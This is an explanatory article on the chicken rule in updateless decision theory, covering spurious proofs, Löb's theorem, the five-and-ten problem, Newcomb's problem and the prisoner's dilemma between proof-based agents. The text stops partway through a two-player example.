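# The Chicken Rule: Agents That Take Any Action They Can Prove They Will Not Take

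## Agents that choose by proof, and the proofs that mislead them

The chicken rule is a clause in the decision procedure of certain idealised agents in mathematical logic and decision theory. These agents are computer programs that choose what to do by searching for formal proofs about the consequences of their own actions. If an agent that follows the rule proves that it will not take some action, it immediately takes that action. If the agent's proof system proves only true statements, no such proof can exist, because taking the action would make the proof's conclusion false. The agent therefore cannot reject a good option by an argument that starts from the premise that it will reject it. Vladimir Nesov and Vladimir Slepnev, two contributors to the discussion site LessWrong, worked out the rule in 2011.

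They were trying to formalize updateless decision theory (UDT), a family of theories in which an agent evaluates the logical consequences of its algorithm giving one output or another. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai (2009) had suggested viewing the physical universe as a program that runs the agent's program as a subroutine. In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev (2010) turned this idea into an algorithm. The universe is a deterministic program U that takes no input and returns a number, the utility. The agent is a program A inside U, and it has the source code of both. The agent searches for proofs of statements of the form "A()=a → U()=u", where A() stands for the output of A and the arrow means "if … then". It then takes the action a with the largest u among the statements it has proved.

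This is odd because a deterministic program has only one output, so all but one of the agent's if-then statements have a false premise. Slepnev's answer was that the statement the agent acts on is still true, because the agent makes its premise true by acting. *Controlling Constant Programs* (2010) adds that the agent cannot prove which of its statements have false premises, though problems arise when an agent can prove this.

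### The logic behind the agent

A proof system, S for short, consists of axioms and rules for deriving further statements from them. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules, so a computer can check it mechanically. The usual choice for S is Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. PA proves, for example, that 2+2=4 and that x+y=y+x for all numbers x and y. Programs and proofs can be coded as numbers, so arithmetic can also express statements such as "program A outputs 5" and "this list of lines is a proof that program A outputs 5".

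The arrow in the agent's statements is the material conditional, so "if P then Q" means only "not P, or Q". "If 7 is even, then 7=100" is therefore true, since 7 is odd. In everyday speech an if-sentence suggests some connection between its two halves, but the material conditional requires none. A related rule, the principle of explosion, is that everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that 7 is even and also not even. Then "7 is even or 7=100" is true because its first half is true, and since 7 is not even, the second half must be true. Once S proves "not P", it also proves "if P then Q" for every Q, which is the consequence that matters for the agent.

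S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, such as 2+2=4 and 2+2≠4. It is sound if everything it proves is true, which is a stronger condition. A standard example of the difference is PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, the enlarged system is consistent too, but it is not sound, because the new axiom is false.

The statement "P is provable in S", written □P, is also a statement of arithmetic. It means that some number codes a proof of P. For instance, □(2+2=4) is true. A true statement may be unprovable in S. If PA is consistent, for example, the statement that it is consistent is true, but PA does not prove it, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A program that lists all proofs will eventually reach a proof of 2+2=4, but it will run forever if it looks for a proof of 2+2=5. A provability oracle is an imagined device that would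 immediately answer that no proof of 2+2=5 exists. No computer can do this in general, but theorists imagine such a device so that they can ignore running time.

The last ingredient is Löb's theorem, which states that if S proves □P → P, then S proves P. S therefore proves "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it proves anyway, even though this implication expresses only confidence in S's own proofs. If PA is consistent, for example, it cannot prove even "if 2+2=5 is provable, then 2+2=5". The theorem also provides a way to prove a statement in S, which is to show inside S that the statement would be true if it were provable. An agent that acts on proofs gives rise to many such statements.

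### Five dollars or ten

Suppose the agent has two actions, 5 and 10. U returns 5 if A()=5 and 10 if A()=10. The statements A()=5 → U()=5 and A()=10 → U()=10 both have short proofs that use only the text of U, and an agent that relies on these two proofs takes action 10.

Other proofs may mislead the agent. If S proves A()=5, it also proves A()≠10, and therefore A()=10 → U()=u for every u, including 0. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls the proof of A()=10 → U()=0 spurious, since taking the ten looks worthless only because the agent takes the five. The harm depends on when the agent stops searching. Slepnev's 2010 agent collected all proofs up to a fixed length and chose the action with the largest payoff among them. He later objected that the limit is an arbitrary constant that nobody can derive from U. But an agent without a limit still has to stop somewhere, and if it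 accepts the first payoff it can prove for each action, it may accept 0 as the value of taking the ten.

This would be harmless if no proof of A()=5 existed, but Löb's theorem can supply one. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) gives the derivation for an agent with a provability oracle. In this example, the agent looks first for a payoff of 5 when it examines action 5, looks first for a payoff of 0 when it examines action 10, and keeps the first payoff that has a proof. An asterisk marks the steps that require this order to be provable in PA.

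1. PA proves A()=5 → U()=5, from the text of U.
2. PA proves □(A()=5 → U()=5), since it can check the proof from step 1.
3. (∗) PA proves that the agent finds this proof and records a payoff of 5 for action 5.
4. Now suppose, within PA, that □(A()=5).
5. Then □(A()≠10), because the agent has only one output.
6. Then □(A()=10 → U()=0), because a conditional with a refuted premise is provable.
7. (∗) Then the agent finds that proof and records a payoff of 0 for action 10.
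8. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five. So PA proves □(A()=5) → A()=5.
9. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()=5.

PA is sound, so the agent really does take the five.

The steps marked with asterisks depend on the agent's search order, because a proof can exist without being the one the agent acts on. At step 3, PA cannot rule out another proof that assigns action 5 a different payoff, since that would amount to proving its own consistency. The step therefore also relies on the fact that the agent tries payoff 5 first. Step 7 relies on the same kind of fact about action 10. Benson-Tilsen points out that if these steps were valid for any search order, the argument would work just as well with the two actions exchanged, and PA would prove both A()=5 and A()=10. An agent that looks first for 10 under action 10 and first for 0 under action 5 does prove A()=10 and gets 10.

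Demski and Garrabrant give a version in which the order is easier to overlook. Their agent spends a long time looking for a proof that taking the five leads to x and taking the ten leads to y, with x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0". If P is provable, the agent will find the proof and take the five, which makes P true. By Löb's theorem, P is therefore provable, so with enough search time the agent always takes the five, and searching longer will not correct the mistake.

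In the comments on Demski and Garrabrant's earlier post *Decision Theory* (2018), Eigil Rischel asked why the mirror-image argument does not lead the agent to take the ten, and settled the question after a reply. The agent needs only a proof to take the five, but taking the ten requires the absence of a proof, which PA cannot certify. Demski added that the asymmetry always comes from the agent's source code. Any search goes through proofs in some order, and although people who build theorem provers do not usually expect it, that order can affect which theorems about the agent are true.

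Looking at short proofs first helps in the simple case, because the non-spurious proofs are very short, but it does not work in general. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012), which credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that checks a proof supplied by a separate program and acts on it if it is valid. Slepnev constructs a supplier whose valid proof leads the agent to the action worth 5. If a long, pointless computation is added before the branch of U that returns 10, the non-spurious proof has to work through that computation, while the spurious one can skip it and stays about as short as before.

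Another repair is to stop the agent from reasoning about itself by replacing A with a constant wherever U calls it, then trying each action and comparing the results. Benson-Tilsen concedes that this works for this U. The goal, though, is an agent that can recognise other copies of itself by deduction, without being told where they are in U and even if they are written in different code. Removing every copy by hand requires already knowing where they all are, which is the problem the theory was meant to solve.

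### The rule

Nesov's remedy still lets the agent reason about itself but changes what it does with one kind of theorem. Before it considers any payoff, the agent follows a rule that Slepnev (2011) states in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*: "if S proves that A()≠a for some action a, then return a."

Suppose S proved A()≠a. The agent would find the proof and take a, unless it first found such a proof about another action, in which case it would take that one. Either way, S would have proved something false. A sound S therefore proves no statement of the form A()≠a, for any action. This rules out spurious proofs of the kind above, since they all depend on proving such a statement.

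In the five-or-ten example, the derivation now fails at step 8. □(A()=5) still implies □(A()≠10), but a proof of A()≠10 now makes the agent take the ten, so S can no longer derive "the agent takes 5" from "the agent provably takes 5". Because S has no proof of A()≠10, the only payoff it can prove for taking the ten is 10, and the agent takes it. The statement A()≠5 is then true, but S cannot prove it, so an agent reasoning within S cannot work out what it will do. Someone outside S can do so by assuming that S is sound.

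One commenter on Slepnev's post proposed a gentler approach, dropping the rule and having the agent choose among the actions it has not proved impossible. The reply was that S's proofs would then determine the choice. If S proves A()=5, the filter removes the ten and the agent takes the five without comparing payoffs, so the theorem is as self-fulfilling as before. Under the chicken rule, the agent would respond to such a proof by taking the ten, which would make the theorem false.

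People sometimes state the rule differently, saying that an agent that proves it will do one thing should do another. Garrabrant stated it this way in the 2018 discussion, and a commenter in 2011 wrote a small program that picks two actions and returns the second if S proves that it returns the first. With two actions, the formulations are equivalent if S proves that the agent takes exactly one of them. "I will take 5" and "I will not take 10" are then equivalent in S, and under both formulations the agent responds to a proof of either by taking the 10.

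With three actions, the two rules differ. Any proof of A()=5 still yields proofs of A()≠10 and A()≠20, so the chicken rule fires whenever the other rule would. But the chicken rule can also fire when the other doesn't, because S can prove that the agent won't take one action without proving which of the remaining two it will take.

The second version of the rule can leave the agent with a smaller payoff than it could have had. Suppose there is also an action 20 that pays 20, and the agent uses only this version: if it proves A()=5 it takes the ten, and if it proves A()=10 or A()=20 it takes the five. Otherwise it searches for a provable payoff for each action in a fixed order, trying 5 first for action 5, 10 first for action 10 and 0 first for action 20. If S proves A()≠20, then S also proves A()=20 → U()=0, so the agent records 0 as the payoff for action 20 and takes the five or the ten,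 whether or not its rule fires. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □(A()≠20) → A()≠20, and therefore, by Löb's theorem, A()≠20. A sound S does not prove A()=5, A()=10 or A()=20, because the agent would respond to any of these proofs by taking a different action. The rule therefore never fires, and the agent takes ten dollars when it could have taken twenty. If the same program used the chicken rule instead, it would respond to a proof of A()≠20 by taking the twenty. A sound S therefore cannot prove A()≠20, and the agent takes the twenty because it pays the most.

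### Where the rule and its name come from

The rule is some months older than its publication. Slepnev's post appeared on 18 December 2011, and in a comment on it Nesov recalled that he had found the explicit form "sometime in April", during discussions on a decision theory mailing list. His wording then was "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". This is the same rule, because an action implies absurdity in S exactly when S proves that the agent does not take it. The list members were then considering agents without oracles, and Nesov was not sure that anyone had published a proof that used the condition. A few days before the post, Slepnev shared a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov pointed out that the chicken rule gave a much cleaner result there. Slepnev confirmed this account, and in his post he credited the basic idea to both of them.

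The post calls this step "Play chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A collision here would be a false theorem in S, because the agent would take an action that S proves it won't take. The universe always swerves in the sense that, if S is sound, no such proof exists.

Nesov (2012), in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, calls the chicken rule the diagonal step and traces it to the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. If a universal predictor could answer this question for every program, a program could run the predictor on itself and do the opposite of what it predicted, so no such predictor exists. In the chicken rule, the agent's proof system takes the predictor's place, and it escapes the same refutation only because it has no theorem of the form A()≠a.

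## Newcomb's problem: the rule in the oracle agent of 2011

Slepnev's 2011 post builds the rule into a complete agent and proves that this agent does well in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb and introduced in the literature by Robert Nozick (1969). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes an agent facing a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). The opaque box holds the million only if a highly accurate predictor has predicted one-boxing. Taking both boxes yields a thousand dollars more than taking the opaque box alone, whatever the opaque box holds, but one-boxers tend to find the million.

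In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, the predictor is simply a second call to the agent's own program. Output 1 stands for one-boxing and output 2 for two-boxing:

```
def U():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0
    if A() == 1:
        return box2
    return box1 + box2
```

The first call to A determines what goes in the opaque box, and the second determines which boxes the agent opens. Both calls return the same number, so the predictor is perfect and the agent cannot get 1,001,000 or nothing.

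The agent A has the source code of U and of itself, and a provability oracle for S. It goes through three steps:

1. For each action a, ask the oracle whether S proves A()≠a. If it does, take a at once. This is the chicken rule.
2. For each action a, find a number u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such number, "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".
3. Take the action with the largest u.

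One reader objected that a program that always outputs 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, without any proofs. That is true, but the oracle agent's three steps contain nothing about boxes or predictors, and Slepnev replied that the oracle agent also gives correct results for many other programs U.

In this problem, step 1 has to keep the spurious statement A()=1 → U()=0 out of the comparison. Nesov points out that an agent whose proof search began with this statement and A()=2 → U()=1000 would two-box, which would make both statements true.

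### Two lemmas

Slepnev's proof that the agent one-boxes consists of two lemmas, or intermediate results.

Lemma 1: S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000.

To prove the first half, assume within S that A()=1. Then U puts 1,000,000 into box 2 and returns the box's contents. For the second half, assume that A()=2. Then box 2 is empty, and U returns 1,000+0. The proof depends on the text of U and the fact that two calls to A agree, but not on the text of A.

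A reader suggested using this last feature as a criterion, so that the agent would trust a conditional that has a proof ignoring A's code. But the agent may be given a scrambled program U′ in which the calls to A are hard to recognise. The post's agent still finds the two values of Lemma 1 and one-boxes, as long as S can prove that U′ and U are equivalent.

Lemma 2: if S is sound, it proves no other value for either action.

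Suppose, for example, that S proved A()=1 → U()=42.

1. By Lemma 1, S also proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000.
2. U has only one output, so S proves that U()=42 and U()=1,000,000 are not both true.
3. S therefore proves A()≠1.
4. The rule therefore fires and makes a theorem of S false, so S is not sound.

The same reasoning excludes a second value for action 2. (Slepnev first wrote that S would be inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" when readers pointed out that S need not prove A()=1 as well.)

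So if S is sound, the rule does not fire at step 1. At step 2 the agent finds 1,000,000 for one-boxing and 1,000 for two-boxing, and can find no other values. At step 3 it takes one box, so A()=1 and U()=1,000,000.

Lemma 2 holds for any universe program U and any action a, whatever the numbers in Newcomb's problem. If S is sound, there is at most one u for which S proves A()=a → U()=u. The rule gives the oracle agent this guarantee. The order of the search therefore does not matter, since every proof the agent could find for an action gives the same payoff. The guarantee also removes the arbitrary limit on proof length in Slepnev's earlier agent. Slepnev describes the result as a notion of optimality relative to S, meaning that if S proves some action is best, the agent takes it.

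The guarantee concerns only what S can prove. Since the agent one-boxes, A()=2 → U()=u is true for every u, including a billion. But S proves it only for u=1,000, so the agent uses that value in the comparison at step 3.

This gap between truth and proof depends on the oracle, which in Slepnev's words puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". When an ordinary program halts, the finite record of its run can always be turned into a proof in S of what the program output. The record of the oracle agent's run includes the oracle's answer that no proof of A()≠1 exists, and S cannot prove that this answer is correct.

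### When an action has no provable payoff

"At most one" allows for none, in which case the agent breaks down at step 2. The two lemmas rule this out for Newcomb's problem, but Slepnev says it is easy to write a universe in which it happens.

Suppose a universe pays 5 if S is consistent and 10 if S is inconsistent, whatever the agent does, and the agent checks action 1 first. If S were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including A()≠1, so the agent would take action 1. S can prove this, so it also proves A()=2 → U()=5, because if the agent takes action 2, S must be consistent.

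S cannot prove either payoff for action 1. A proof of A()=1 → U()=5 would amount to a proof that if the agent takes action 1, S is consistent. S also proves that if S is inconsistent, the agent takes action 1. S would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. If S instead proved A()=1 → U()=10, the agent would compare 10 with 5, take action 1 and receive 5, so S would have proved a falsehood. A sound S therefore proves no payoff for action 1, and the agent breaks down, although every action would have yielded 5.

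Slepnev hoped that the universes in which the agent does not break down would roughly match the informal class of "fair" problems, in which the payoff depends only on the agent's action, but he said he had no strong argument for this. A universe that rewards an agent for having a particular source code is unfair, and one can construct such a universe to punish any given decision theory. The universe whose payoff is always 5 suggests that the match is loose, because that payoff does not depend on the agent's source code.

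As a fix, a reader proposed assigning a payoff of 0 to any action with no provable payoff and then choosing as before. Slepnev agreed that this would work but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal, because universes with missing payoffs often come from games between non-identical players, and he did not want to suggest that he had a good solution for those games.

Step 3 also assumes that the agent can compare any two payoffs. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* (cousin_it is Slepnev's username) observes that this holds for natural and rational numbers but is a problem for real numbers. It suggests looking for lower bounds instead, such as A()=1 → U()≥1,000,000. If S is sound, the agent receives at least the amount S has proved for the action it takes.

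### Why the proof takes place outside S

S proves Lemma 1 but cannot prove that the rule never fires, a fact Lemma 2 relies on. The rule never fires only if S has no proof of A()≠1 and none of A()≠2. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so if S lacks a proof of any statement, it is consistent. This argument can be carried out in S, so if S proved that the rule never fires, it would also prove its own consistency.

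*Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* shows why a consistent system like PA cannot prove its own consistency. Let G be a sentence that PA proves is equivalent to "G has no proof in PA". By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, then G has no proof in PA. PA can prove this conditional statement. If PA also proved that it is consistent, it could prove that G has no proof in PA. This is equivalent to G, so PA would prove G, which by the first theorem would make it inconsistent.

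Slepnev's proof that A()=1 must therefore take place in some system other than S. One reader of the post missed this and argued that nobody should trust a system that can carry out the proof. The reader reasoned that such a system also proves A()≠2, and that the agent responds to a proof of A()≠2 by taking both boxes, so the system has proved something false.

This argument is correct about S, and it explains why a sound S does not prove A()=1. But the agent consults only S, while a person analysing the agent can use a stronger system. If S is Peano arithmetic (PA), as assumed earlier, the analysis can use a system like ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. ZFC proves that PA is sound, and therefore also proves Lemma 2, A()=1 and A()≠2. The ZFC proof of A()≠2 does not trigger the chicken rule, because the agent's oracle answers questions about proofs in PA, and PA does not prove A()≠2.

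The agent would also one-box if S were ZFC, but the analysis would then have to assume that ZFC is sound, which ZFC cannot prove. However strong S is, the guarantee needs an assumption about S that S does not prove. The reader eventually traced the confusion to using common sense both as the agent's system and as the system for reasoning about the agent.

### Asking an oracle about programs that call it

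Another reader doubted that the oracle could answer the agent's questions. A halting oracle decides membership in the fixed set of all pairs of a program and an input on which that program halts. The definition of this set depends on what the programs do, so it would be circular if they could consult an oracle for the same set. But the agent asks about A and U, which both call the oracle.

The reply was that the agent asks the oracle whether a certain search program halts, not whether A halts or what A returns. The search program goes through all the proofs in S until it finds a proof of A()≠1. It calls no oracle. It only checks whether strings of symbols follow the rules of S, and A occurs in those strings as text, so asking whether the search halts is not circular.

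S needs some axioms about the oracle to prove anything about programs that call it. Slepnev thought that very weak axioms would be enough. The proof seems to need only that the oracle gives the same output for the same input, so that the two calls to A return the same value.

The post's title refers to a halting oracle and its agent uses a provability oracle, but either can replace the other. The search program shows how a halting oracle can answer questions about provability. *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know* suggests using a provability oracle to decide halting, by asking it whether PA proves that a given program halts after some number of steps. If PA proves this, the program does halt, because what PA proves is true of the ordinary numbers. If the program halts, PA can prove it by checking the run.

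The agent can even be defined without a program or an oracle. In *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, Nisan (2012) defines it as a formula of arithmetic that is true of one action and false of the others. "PA proves that the agent does not take action a" is an arithmetical statement, so the only obstacle is that the formula has to mention itself. The diagonal lemma, a standard theorem of logic, provides formulas that refer to their own code numbers. According to Slepnev's later slides, *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, programs with provability oracles and sentences of PA are equivalent ways of describing such agents.

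### The prisoner's dilemma with a copy

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D). In Nisan's version, both get 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, so the usual recommendation is to defect.

Now let both players run the program A, and let U return the first player's payoff. U again contains two calls to A, but the second call gives the opponent's move instead of the prediction. S proves A()=C → U()=1 and A()=D → U()=0, because if A returns C, both players cooperate, and if it returns D, both defect. The payoffs 2 and −1 would require A to return two different values. The rule guarantees that a sound S proves no other payoff for either action, so both players cooperate.

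An agent that makes itself unpredictable can still cooperate, even though each player has to count on the other. Nesov explains that the rule only has to keep statements like "the first player cooperates" unprovable. Cooperation needs only conditional statements, such as "if the first player cooperates, the second player cooperates", and these can remain provable.

The argument is this short only because the two calls are identical. In Nisan's version, each player also receives a number, 0 or 1, that gives its position in the game. The players then run the same program on different inputs, and PA has to prove that their outputs agree. The proof can't assume that the rule never fires, so it must show that both players would take the same action even if the rule fired. Nisan proved that they cooperate, at first using Löb's theorem. Slepnev suspected that a properly symmetric agent would not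 need the theorem, and Nisan later posted a proof without it.

Nisan also considered the game with the labels C and D exchanged, so that D is the cooperative move. This is a separate problem because the agent takes D when neither action is provably better. The post left this case as a conjecture, which Nisan later proved in the comments.

Slepnev had no comparable result for players who are not copies. He considered the case of players with different algorithms moderately difficult and the case of players with different payoffs very difficult, with "no foothold at all". One test case was an opponent that cooperates if S proves that both players make the same move. Slepnev argued that the oracle agent would break down against this opponent and that the opponent would defect. Another participant found a fatal mistake in his argument, and the discussion did not settle the case.

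A much simpler program can also cooperate with its copies. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the opponent's source code is byte-for-byte identical to its own. It defects if even one variable has a different name. The oracle agent does not compare source code, so it can cooperate with a copy written in different code if S proves that the two programs have the same output. *Math for AI safety* also covers programs that use Löb's theorem to cooperate provably with opponents that are not copies, without being exploitable.

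### A consistent theory for every action

In the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Nesov concluded more generally that the rule ensures S yields a consistent theory of the consequences of each possible action. If S with the added axiom A()=2 proved a contradiction, S alone would prove A()≠2, which the rule prevents when S is sound. The enlarged system is therefore consistent, even though its new axiom is false for an agent that one-boxes. It describes a world in which the agent takes both boxes, and it proves U()=1,000. Adding A()=1 instead gives a theory in which U()=1,000,000.

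A consistent theory cannot contain two different values for U(), so each action is guaranteed to have at most one payoff. Nesov at first thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, because any formal theory that is true of the actual world would yield a consistent theory of each world in which the agent acts differently.

He then decided that the construction was less interesting than he had suspected, because one can get the same result more easily by replacing every occurrence of A in U with a program that always gives the same output as A but that S cannot analyse. A stronger system can confirm that the two programs are equivalent, while S can no longer refute any action, so every action again has a consistent theory. But this method requires finding every copy of A in U, as does replacing A with a constant.

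An agent that follows the chicken rule avoids this search because every copy of its program contains the clause. Nesov suggested that an agent might make itself incomprehensible to any given S this way, without anyone modifying U, but he could not see how to do the same for an agent that one cannot change. The rule supplies consistent alternatives for an agent that contains it, but no way to find out what would have happened if some other program had acted differently.

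## Two actions checked in order: how much consistency the rule needs

Slepnev first wrote that a proof of A()≠a would make S inconsistent, then weakened "inconsistent" to "unsound". Which word fits depends on when the agent checks the action. If S proves that the agent will not take the first action it checks, S is inconsistent. If S proves this about a later action, S is unsound but may still be consistent, in which case the agent takes that action however low its utility.

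Consider an oracle agent with two actions, a and b. It first asks the oracle whether S proves A()≠a, and then whether S proves A()≠b. Two facts about provability, both of which S can prove about itself, are enough to work out what such proofs would imply. If S proves P, it also proves □P, because it can check the proof. If S proves both P → Q and P, it also proves Q.

S also needs an axiom that the oracle's answers are correct, since otherwise it could not prove what the agent does after receiving an answer. The analysis of Newcomb's problem needed only the weaker assumption that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Slepnev expected the stronger axiom to do no harm.

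### From inconsistency to iterated inconsistency

A participant in the discussion of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gave the argument for action a:

1. If S proves A()≠a, the agent takes a. This follows from the text of A, so S proves it too: □(A()≠a) → A()=a.
2. Now suppose that S does prove A()≠a.
3. Then S proves □(A()≠a), by checking that proof.
4. From lines 1 and 3, S proves A()=a.
5. S has now proved both A()≠a and A()=a, so it is inconsistent.

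Conversely, an inconsistent S proves everything, including A()≠a. The statements □(A()≠a) and □⊥ are therefore equivalent, and S can prove that they are.

A small example from Slepnev's slides requires only that PA be consistent. Someone asks an agent whether it wants chocolate, but gives it chocolate only if it says no. The agent says yes if PA proves "if I say yes, I get chocolate", and otherwise says no. Saying yes means getting no chocolate, so the if-then statement is equivalent to "I do not say yes". The agent therefore says yes only if PA proves that it does not, which is the chicken rule applied to a single action. By the argument above, PA has such a proof only if it is inconsistent, so if PA is consistent, the agent says no and gets the chocolate.

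For action b, the argument fails at line 1. If S proves A()≠b, the agent may still take a, because it checks a first and may have found a proof of A()≠a. A reader of Slepnev's post raised this objection. To conclude that the agent takes b, S would have to prove that A()≠a has no proof, and so prove its own consistency.

S can prove something weaker, namely that if A()≠b is provable and S is consistent, then the agent takes b. Suppose again that S proves A()≠b:

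1. S proves □(A()≠b).
2. S therefore proves "if S is consistent, then A()=b".
3. Since S also proves A()≠b, it proves "S is inconsistent".

The conclusion is □□⊥, which means that S proves □⊥, the statement that S is inconsistent. S can prove this even if it is consistent. But S+Con(S), the theory obtained by adding Con(S) to S as an axiom, would then prove both that S is consistent and that it is not. A proof of A()≠b therefore shows that S+Con(S) is inconsistent, but leaves open whether S is.

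The converse holds here too. If S proves its own inconsistency, it proves that A()≠a is provable, so it proves that the agent takes a and therefore does not take b. So □(A()≠b) is equivalent to □□⊥.

The participants in 2011 considered only two actions, and one admitted not knowing how to handle a longer list. The following derivation extends the same steps to a list of any length. The notation □ⁿ⊥ means ⊥ with n boxes in front of it, so □²⊥ is □□⊥ and □⁰⊥ is ⊥. The claim is that S proves "the agent does not take the n-th action on its list" exactly when □ⁿ⊥ is true, that is, when S proves □ⁿ⁻¹⊥.

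Suppose the claim holds for all the earlier actions, and that S can prove this. Each of □⊥, □²⊥ and so on implies the next, so the rule fires before the n-th action exactly when □ⁿ⁻¹⊥ is true. S therefore proves that if the n-th action has a disproof and □ⁿ⁻¹⊥ is false, the agent takes the n-th action. If S disproves the n-th action, it also proves that this disproof exists, and so it proves □ⁿ⁻¹⊥. Conversely, if S proves □ⁿ⁻¹⊥, it proves that the agent takes an earlier action, and so disproves the n-th.

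The rule requires more of S as the list gets longer. With one action on the list, S must be consistent. With two, S+Con(S) must be consistent. With three, S must remain consistent when "S+Con(S) is consistent" is added as an axiom. No finite number of these requirements is enough for lists of every length.

If S is sound, it meets all of these conditions. A sound S is consistent, so □⊥ is false. S proves nothing false, so it does not prove □⊥, which means □□⊥ is also false. S therefore does not prove □□⊥ either, and the same step works for any number of boxes.

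If S never proves that a proof exists when there is none, the rule will not fire. Full soundness also ensures that the agent receives the payoff S has proved for the chosen action. Without full soundness, S could meet every requirement above and still contain a false axiom that affects what it proves about U.

### A consistent system that makes the rule fire

These distinctions matter if the two-action agent uses an S that is consistent but not sound, such as PA with the extra axiom "PA is inconsistent".

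1. S proves that PA is inconsistent, by its extra axiom.
2. Every proof in PA is also a proof in S, so S proves that S is inconsistent.
3. S therefore proves that it has a proof of A()≠a, and that the agent responds by taking a.
4. So S proves A()=a, and therefore A()≠b.

S is consistent and proves A()=a, so it does not prove A()≠a, and the oracle's answer about a is no. But S does prove A()≠b, so the oracle's answer about b is yes and the agent takes b, which makes the theorem A()=a false.

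The agent takes b before looking at any payoffs, so it would take b even if b cost it a million dollars. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that uses this S and checks one-boxing first will take both boxes and get 1,000. If it checks two-boxing first, it will take only the opaque box and get 1,000,000. In both cases S proves the correct payoff for each action, but the agent never compares the payoffs.

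A participant in the 2011 discussion had proved that the agent takes b if S is consistent and S+Con(S) is not. That proof assumed that a and b were the only actions, but the assumption is unnecessary. S proves A()=a in this situation, and a consistent S that proves A()=a does not prove A()≠a. The agent therefore takes the action it checks second, even if it has more than two actions.

Other unsound systems make the rule fire on a later action. If the extra axiom is "PA proves that PA is inconsistent", the system is still consistent and does not prove its own inconsistency. But it does prove □□⊥, so the agent skips a and b and takes the third action, c.

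| Proof system S | Simplest true statement of the form □ⁿ⊥ | What an agent with actions a, b and c does |
|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistent system | □⊥ | Takes a |
| PA + "PA is inconsistent" | □□⊥ | Takes b |
| PA + "PA proves that PA is inconsistent" | □□□⊥ | Takes c |
| PA | None | Goes on to look for payoffs |

### Nisan's agents and their one assumption

Because Nisan's agents are formulas of arithmetic, they need no axiom about an oracle. Like the oracle agent, they are not computable. Each agent chooses between C and D by the first of these clauses that applies:

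1. If PA proves that the agent does not take D, it takes D.
2. If PA proves that the agent does not take C, it takes C.
3. If, for some x greater than y, PA proves that C would yield x and D would yield y, it takes C.
4. Otherwise it takes D.

The first two clauses are the chicken rule, with D checked before C. Nisan's Lemma 1 describes when they apply:

- If PA proves that the agent does not take D, PA is inconsistent.
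- If PA is inconsistent, the agent takes D.
- If PA proves that the agent does not take C, PA+Con(PA) is inconsistent.
- If PA is consistent but PA+Con(PA) is not, the agent takes C.

Nisan assumes that PA+Con(PA) is consistent. This assumption follows from the soundness of PA but is much weaker, and with two actions it is exactly what is needed to keep the rule from firing.

The lemma also does some work inside PA, where the assumption is not available. To show that the players in Nisan's prisoner's dilemma cooperate, PA has to prove that they act alike whether or not the rule fires. The version of the proof that avoids Löb's theorem deals with three cases:

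1. PA is inconsistent. Both players take D.
2. PA is consistent but PA+Con(PA) is not. Both players take C.
3. PA+Con(PA) is consistent, so the rule does not fire for either player.

In case 3, suppose that one player takes C. By clause 3, PA has proved a higher payoff for C than for D. C can yield only 1 (if the other player also takes C) or −1, and D only 0 (if the other player also takes D) or 2. If PA proved any other payoff for an action, it would prove that the player does not take that action, which Lemma 1 excludes in this case. C's payoff is higher only if C yields 1 and D yields 0, so PA has proved that the other player takes C if this one takes C, and D if this one takes D. PA can then prove the same two payoffs for the other player, who also takes C. By symmetry, neither player takes C without the other.

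The players act alike in all three cases. PA can carry out the whole argument, so it proves that C yields 1 and D yields 0. Outside PA, the assumption that PA+Con(PA) is consistent implies that clauses 1 and 2 do not apply, so both players take C by clause 3.

The assumption is also used when the labels are swapped, so that D is the cooperative move. A similar case analysis shows that PA proves a payoff of 0 for C and 1 for D. But the agent takes D only if clause 3 does not apply, so Nisan also has to rule out a spurious proof that C has the higher payoff. If there were such a proof, PA would prove two different payoffs for C or for D, and would therefore prove that the agent does not take that action. By Lemma 1, this would make PA+Con(PA) inconsistent.

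### Two players who check in opposite orders

Cases 1 and 2 of Nisan's proof work because both players check D before C. In March 2013 Karl, another LessWrong contributor, showed what can happen when they do not. Slepnev's description of the oracle agent does not specify the order of its checks, and Karl had thought it obvious that the order would not matter.

Karl's example is a prisoner's dilemma between two oracle agents that use PA. Player A checks D first and player A′ checks C first, but they are otherwise identical. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets 0. The other payoffs in this table are illustrative, and the first number in each cell is A's:

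| | A′ cooperates | A′ defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

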